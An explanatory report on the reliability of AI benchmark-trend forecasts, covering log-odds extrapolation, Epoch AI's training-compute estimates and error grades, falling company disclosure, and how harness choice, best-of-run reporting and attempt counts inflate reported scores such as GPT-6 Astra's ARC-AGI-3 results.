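# How reliable are extrapolations of AI benchmark trends built on company-reported compute and scores?

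## How a benchmark forecast is built

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems or bugs in real software that a model has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right, and on most benchmarks it rises from one generation of models to the next. For example, accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND. A benchmark forecast extends a trend like this beyond the last known result to estimate what a future model will score or when models will reach a chosen score.

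Much of the rise in benchmark scores comes from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is an order of magnitude, or ten times, larger. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models, the most capable of their day, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Algorithmic progress also raises scores, because better methods achieve the same performance with less compute.

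### Two ways to extend a trend

A compute-based forecast starts from the relationship between training compute and benchmark score. An early example, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), fits a curve to the scores of 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and extends it to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a similar curve to newer models. The curve gives a predicted score for a given amount of compute. To predict when models will reach that score, the forecaster must also assume how fast compute will grow.

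A calendar forecast plots scores against the models' release dates instead of their training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* for AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), because the training compute of most frontier models is no longer public. They concede that a release date does not in itself make a model better. The date stands in for compute growth and algorithmic progress together, so the forecast holds only as long as their combined pace does. If a chip shortage halved compute growth, the forecaster would have to guess how much to slow the trend, because a calendar forecast, unlike a compute-based one, has no compute figure to adjust.

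Forecasters often use judgement as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the testing organisation METR, forecast the best model's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains her reasoning. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent doublings might have come faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

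### The steps in one published forecast

The agent forecast by Pimpale and colleagues shows the whole sequence. They collected release dates as inputs and took scores from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development. On two of the three, they ran 17 models in one simple harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts and limits on time or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%. So they made two forecasts, one from their own uniform runs and one that also drew on the best results from public leaderboards.

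Next they placed the models on one scale. A single benchmark distinguishes between models over only part of the range from weak to strong, so they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, can serve the same purpose.

The forecasters fitted a straight line from release date to Elo rating, using only models that no earlier model had beaten, and an S-shaped curve from Elo rating to benchmark score, using all the models. They extended the line to January 2026 to get a rating, then used the S-curve to convert that rating into a predicted score on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best ones. They also ran the calculation in reverse to estimate when models would reach 90%.

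### Why percentages need another scale

A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and a straight line sooner or later crosses both limits. Forecasters therefore convert percentages into log-odds, also called logits. The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 30% has −0.85, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches the differences between scores near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 units, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, about six times as much. This fits the common experience that the last few tasks on a benchmark are much harder to solve than those in the middle.

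A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, when the forecaster converts it back to percentages:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the input to the forecast, such as the logarithm of compute, the release date, or a rating such as Elo, and a and b are the fitted parameters. When x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, b is the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute.

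Benchmark scores don't necessarily follow a sigmoid. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two did about equally well in tenfold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time and predicts it from the rest. Because this test mostly fills gaps among known scores, it gives little evidence about which shape will fit scores beyond that range, where the two predictions differ.

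The forecaster must also choose the curve's lower and upper limits. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25%, so the curve should level off there rather than at zero. A faulty answer key can put the real ceiling below 100%. Scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, can exceed 1, so Pimpale and colleagues set its ceiling at 1.67, based on its makers' estimates of the best achievable results.

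The log-odds of a 0% score are undefined, and a series of zeros has no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI found that forecasts need some visible progress, because a steep rise is hard to predict from weak models alone. *Hinted Scaling Laws* describes a way around this, which is to fit one law to small models' scores with and without hints, then use it to predict how larger models will score without hints.

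### An invented example

In an invented example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 30% on a benchmark, and a newer one trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 50%. In log-odds, the score rises from −0.85 to 0, a gain of 0.85 for a tenfold increase in compute.

If compute grows 5x a year from there, it rises by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so the log-odds rise by 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.59 a year. The forecast is then about 64% after one year and 77% after two. If compute grows only 3x a year, the log-odds rise by 0.40 a year, and the forecast is about 60% after one year and 69% after two.

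A straight line in percentages, at 20 points per factor of ten, would have given 64% and 78% in the 5x case, almost the same answer. But at 10^29 FLOP the straight line reaches an impossible 110%, while the log-odds line gives 93%.

Small differences in score can also shift the forecast date by a lot. The date depends on compute growth as well, and the forecast reaches 90% after 3.7 years if compute grows 5x a year, or after 5.4 years if it grows 3x a year.

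The example treats both compute figures and both scores as correct, and it leaves out algorithmic progress and any change of harness. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5x a year | 64% | 77% |
| Compute grows 3x a year | 60% | 69% |
| 5x, but the newer model really used 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 61% | 71% |
| 5x, and better methods add the effect of another doubling of compute each year | 70% | 84% |
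| 5x, but the newer model owed 8 of its 50 points to a better harness | 59% | 68% |

In the last row, the newer model would have scored 42% in the old harness, so the true rise per factor of ten is 0.52. Later scores in the new harness start from 50% and rise more slowly than forecast. The error is in the slope, so it grows the further the forecast extrapolates.

If both compute figures had been too low by the same factor, the forecast would not have changed, because the slope depends only on the ratio between them. If the newer model also had better methods, part of its 20-point gain came from them, but the fit counts that part as an effect of compute. This doesn't distort the forecast while methods and compute keep advancing in the same proportion, but it does once one of them slows.

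### Who makes these forecasts, and what for

A handful of organisations produce most of these forecasts. Epoch AI tracks compute, scores and algorithmic efficiency and extrapolates the trend in each. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests agents on software and AI research tasks and maintains the time-horizon trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is its latest update on public models. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, combines several trends to estimate when AI will have very general abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts instead of fitting curves.

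Sarma and colleagues judge this field immature. A single team or person usually produces an influential model, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or test other assumptions. (Language models drafted most of the text of their own review, which the four RAND researchers then checked and revised.)

In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised stronger protections once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and a benchmark forecast gives them an estimate of how long they have to prepare those protections. Anthropic has also set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company checking whether it had reached that threshold, and that the slope of the company's internal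 test scores was a main piece of evidence. Outsiders cannot redo the check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The report still influenced forecasters and public debate within days, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics' complaint that too much was missing.

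Thresholds can also be set in terms of training compute. Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds easier to administer but crude, because models trained with the same compute can differ in ability and companies often keep their compute figures secret.

Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026. Sarma and colleagues treat large technology firms' spending as an implicit forecast, though a partly circular one, because the firms that invest most are often those that predict the fastest progress. Forecasts may also help bring about what they predict. For example, Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around.

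### A score, a capability, an effect

Forecasters can make three different kinds of claim from a rising curve. The narrowest is a prediction of a score, for example, that agents will reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. Anyone can check that prediction against a published score if the benchmark and harness are clearly specified.

Forecasting general capability requires a step beyond extrapolating benchmark scores. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast from November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. No benchmark's top score marks that point. One of their methods estimates how much each additional ECI point speeds up software research, then extrapolates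 that relation. It gives July or December 2027, depending on what they assume about the gains from AI so far. Even if the curve through the scores is sound, the date could be wrong, because the relation between score and research speed is estimated separately and has its own errors.

The broadest claim is about an effect in the world, such as lost jobs or faster economic growth. The Indian Express points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, though readers have drawn conclusions about both from it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark trends differ from real work even before any wider effect is considered. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI handles much shorter pieces of real research work than the extrapolated trends imply.

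Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably changes society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the delay for AI may be far shorter. But a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

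## Where training compute figures come from

For most leading models, nobody outside the company knows the true amount of training compute, so forecasters rely on estimates. Many come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 AI models. The quality of an estimate depends mainly on how much the developer has published.

### The two standard calculations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that explains the calculations, prefers to count a training run's operations directly. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. When a language model processes a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual formula:

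training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the parameters in use.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

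The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s. With a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% it would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

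Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. OpenAI did not state the format for iGPT-L, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company trained the model in 2020. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one V100, the unstated format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

### What has to be guessed for a closed model

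Developers of closed models usually withhold the parameter count, the number of tokens and most hardware details. Sometimes they give only a hint, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, is therefore based on whatever evidence Epoch could find.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
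| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's own figure |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports about hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company remarks about cost |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with estimates for other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |

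Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o have the same number in the table, but Llama's was calculated by multiplying published figures and GPT-4o's was estimated from test results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure in the table is roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is scaled up from a guess about the much earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any error in the older figure carries over to the newer one.

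Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how much a training compute figure can depend on assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100 chip-hours. It combined details about Grok 3 with an assumption about how much xAI scaled up, and it warns that the company's public statements "are often vague". In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reports one of those statements, that Grok 4 took ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. That ratio is of little use for estimating Grok 4's compute without the Grok 3 amount.

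Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Running for 246 million H100-hours at the chip's 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate implies 57% utilisation. That is above Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50%, which would give between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Using a faster 8-bit format for part of the run could explain the difference.

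Two of Epoch AI's analyses imply quite different amounts of training compute for GPT-4.5. Its list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently inferred from benchmark scores. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The midpoints of those ranges, at 40% utilisation, give about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the listed figure. Even the low ends, at 30% utilisation, give 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

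### Epoch's error grades

Epoch AI grades each entry in its database by how far off it could be. Since June 2024, each grade has stood for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Stated error, up or down | When it applies | Range around an estimate of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | The developer reports the value, or the only guess is a narrow one such as utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
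| Likely | 10x | Important details, such as number format, are ambiguous | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31x | Training time and hardware are mostly credible guesses | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

Each entry's grade describes whichever is least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. The compute figure in an entry graded Likely may therefore be more certain than the grade indicates.

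The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a wider range than most people who follow the subject would think plausible. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels. It classes the same GPT-4 estimate as "low-precision" and the Grok 3 estimate as "high-precision", even though xAI never published a full account of the Grok 3 training run.

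These ranges matter for regulation as well as forecasting. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had passed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out that they had passed it.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

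Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and apparently for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5 and GLM-4-Plus. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, it combined benchmark scores with other evidence. Epoch AI used 11 benchmark-based estimates in a comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models, and described them as more speculative than most of its other figures.

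To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. These errors are smaller than Epoch AI allows for entries labeled Likely. However, the test used models with published details, and closed models may use methods that the published ones don't.

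The method assumes that a given score takes about the same compute in every model. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, its model scores higher with the same compute, and the curve overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high.

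Using a compute figure inferred from benchmark scores to predict benchmark scores is circular. Suppose models with known compute score 60% on a test when trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A closed model also scores 60%, so a forecaster records its compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP and adds it to the data. The new point lies exactly on the curve and makes the fit look better supported. But it would lie there whether the company had used 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because the forecaster used the curve to place it. Taking the median over many benchmarks reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since every input is still a score.

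Epoch AI tells users to leave these values out of any analysis of scores against compute, and the database has a field for filtering them. The filter may miss estimates that rest mainly on a company statement but were also influenced by benchmark scores. For example, Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25, partly because the model outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks.

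Plotting benchmark-based compute estimates against release dates avoids that circularity, because the chart doesn't include scores. Adding the 11 estimates to the comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models did not noticeably change the growth rates. Such estimates can still bias the trend if newer models need less compute to reach the same score.

### What companies publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the total training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Meta still published the main figures for Llama 3.1 in 2024, but it released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

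*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed a figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for a model, but it gave no compute figure in 2025.

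Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter, and 55 of the 100 were completely new. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Without a model's size, outsiders can't use the parameter formula.

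Regulators may know more about training compute than developers publish. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated as one that may pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission and keep technical documentation that includes the compute used. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish the compute figure. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so by March 2026.

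A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to decide which developers it covers, but it requires them to publish safety frameworks, not compute figures.

Financial filings have so far added little information about training compute. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and Strauss and O'Reilly criticize the company for leaving out its contracts to buy computing power (*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, 2026). Even those contracts would only give an upper bound on the company's total compute, not the amount used for any one model.

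### The missing figures for 2026

In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. No public compute estimate seems to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these include models that advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. The limit also covers reinforcement learning, according to backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). According to a reply to the post, the largest Claude models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

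McCandlish attributes much of Claude's recent improvement to better algorithms. If he is right, estimates of Claude's training compute based on benchmark scores would now be too high, and a forecaster who used them would attribute gains from better algorithms to extra compute. The claim may not apply to other companies. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it has no access to their figures, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's.

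The statement also affects estimates of how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, compute would have grown from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023 to about 2.6 × 10^27 by 2026. If a leading Claude model used just under 10^26, growth over the same three years would have been at most about 1.7x a year.

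These rates can both be right because the largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. A forecaster who applies the growth rate of the largest runs to the models with the best scores will greatly overestimate the next one's compute.

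### Why one figure no longer describes a model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection. They then improve its behaviour and skills in post-training, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so forecasters could ignore post-training compute.

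Epoch AI argues that, starting around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning techniques made extra post-training compute unusually valuable for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. It estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

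GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had previously increased compute by about 100 times from each whole-numbered GPT to the next. Epoch's explanation is that extra post-training on a smaller model improved performance more than extra pretraining did. Doing the same post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and competition from Anthropic and others left OpenAI little time. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total research compute probably grew, since its projected spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

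On a chart of score against training compute, GPT-5 would appear to the left of GPT-4.5 and, on many tests, above it. On those tests, a forecaster who fitted a line through the two points would conclude that more training compute lowers scores.

Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon make up a large share of total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but without a published compute figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the prediction was right.

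Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to estimate from outside. The model generates many attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from some of them, which takes about six. The usual formula doesn't count generated tokens that the developer discards. The hardware method is harder to apply too, because chips run less efficiently while a model generates text. In an analysis of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining.

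It is also unclear which compute to include in a model's total. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, part of the large model's compute arguably also counts toward the smaller model's total. Epoch AI raises this question but has no settled answer.

Inference compute, which a model uses while answering, affects scores but isn't included in training compute figures. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 50 times as much compute. It may then score higher, although its training compute hasn't changed. This is why Epoch AI didn't infer training compute from the scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

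### How errors in compute change a forecast

As the invented example showed, an error that changes every compute figure by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged. Errors distort the slope when they differ between models, for instance when the older figure comes from a published paper and the newest one is a guess.

Suppose compute grows 5x a year, or 125x over three years. If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from the first and last points, and the last is too high by a factor of three, the growth appears to be 375x, or 7.2x a year. If the last point is too low by a factor of three, the growth appears to be 42x, or 3.5x a year. In general, an error by a factor of k in the last point multiplies or divides the estimated annual growth rate over T years by k^(1/T).

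| Error in the last figure | Apparent growth over three years | Apparent growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.5x to 7.2x a year | 4.2x to 6.0x a year |
| 10x | 2.3x to 10.8x a year | 3.4x to 7.3x a year |
| 31x | 1.6x to 15.7x a year | 2.8x to 8.9x a year |

More data points reduce the effect of any one error, which is why Epoch AI's interval for frontier growth is only 4x to 6x. The estimate still depends on which models are counted. In Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models, compute outside China grew 4.8x a year among the ten largest models at each date, but 4.2x a year for the largest model alone.

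Random errors have a different effect when a forecaster fits benchmark scores to compute. They don't cancel out, even with a great deal of data. Some models appear to have used more compute than they did and others less, so the points spread out sideways while their scores stay the same. The line through them becomes flatter. If the errors are independent of both the true compute and the score, the expected slope is:

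fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of true compute, var(x) is its variance across the models in the fit, and var(error) is the variance of the errors on the same scale. The errors distort the fit more when they are large compared with the spread in compute across the models.

If models are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of training compute, as in Epoch AI's 2023 study of benchmark performance, the variance of their compute on a base-10 logarithmic scale is 5²/12 = 2.08. Over one order of magnitude, it is only 1/12 = 0.083. If errors in the compute estimates follow a bell curve on the same scale, their variance is 0.084 for a 90% interval of 3x in either direction, 0.37 for 10x, and 0.82 for 31x.

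| Grade of every compute figure | Share of true slope left, five orders of magnitude | Share of true slope left, one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (3x) | 96% | 50% |
| Likely (10x) | 85% | 18% |
| Speculative (31x) | 72% | 9% |

Even poor compute estimates preserve most of the slope over the wide range, but good estimates lose half of it over the narrow range. In the invented example, halving the slope would lower the two-year forecast from 77% to 64% with compute still growing 5x a year.

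Recent frontier models are closer to the narrow case. If they all lie within a factor of three of each other in training compute, as most of the best models did for two and a half years after GPT-4, a fit to Confident figures would recover only about 18% of the true slope. Few closed models have figures that good. Adding older and smaller models widens the range, but their scores reflect older methods, so the fit mixes algorithmic progress with the effect of compute.

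A flattened line can still predict well for another model from the same range if the forecaster's estimate of its compute is equally rough. But when the forecaster extrapolates to ten times more compute, the line understates the gain.

The formula doesn't apply to compute figures inferred from benchmark scores, because their errors depend on the scores. If a model does unusually well for its compute, the inferred figure is too high, which moves the model back towards the curve used to make the estimate. Including models with inferred compute therefore makes the fit look more precise and pulls it towards the earlier curve, whether or not that curve was right.

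## What a company-reported score measures

Companies produce most of the benchmark scores for their own frontier models. Outside checks arrive weeks to months after a release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). The newest point on a forecaster's chart is therefore usually company-reported, and it has a large influence on the slope.

A company-reported score can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on the test conditions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint result of the model, the benchmark version, the prompts and tools, the resources the model may use while answering, the grading method and the date.

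*Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 22 cases in which testing conventions changed a reported success rate or what it meant. LLaMA-65B has two published MMLU scores 14.9 points apart, and GPT-4o has two SWE-bench Verified scores 15.6 points apart. In another case, changing only the prompt template moved a score by 24.6 points. These examples show how large a gap can get but not how large it usually is, because they are all cases where the numbers disagreed.

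### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on the same unpublished games.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

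| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

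The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW, which had earlier repeated the comparison, points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

The mix-up distorts a forecast more than it distorts the percentages. In log-odds, the like-for-like rise is 3.0 units and the mixed one is 9.4, so the mixed pair gives a slope about three times as steep. Scores this close to 100% are poor inputs in any case, because small percentage differences become large in log-odds. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, a difference of 2.7 units, which is almost as large as the whole like-for-like gain from Sol to Astra.

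### Attempts, effort and limits

OpenAI notes under its tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The highest of several noisy results is too high on average. Suppose a model has the same true score at six effort levels, and random errors in each result have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the six results will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.7.

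Google's score of 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is the best of three runs, according to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). The report's figure for Claude Opus 5 is the average of seven runs. Reporting the best run biases scores upward by a fairly steady amount if the number of runs stays the same, and by a growing amount if it increases with each new model.

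Giving the model several attempts at each task makes a larger difference. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. If Sol's chance of success had been 55.9% on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 96% within four, so many of the tasks it failed were probably too hard for it.

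Astra leads Sol by 32 percentage points with one attempt and 31 with four, but in log-odds its lead grows from 1.8 to 4.0. The number of attempts can therefore change the measured rate of progress even when it is the same for both models.

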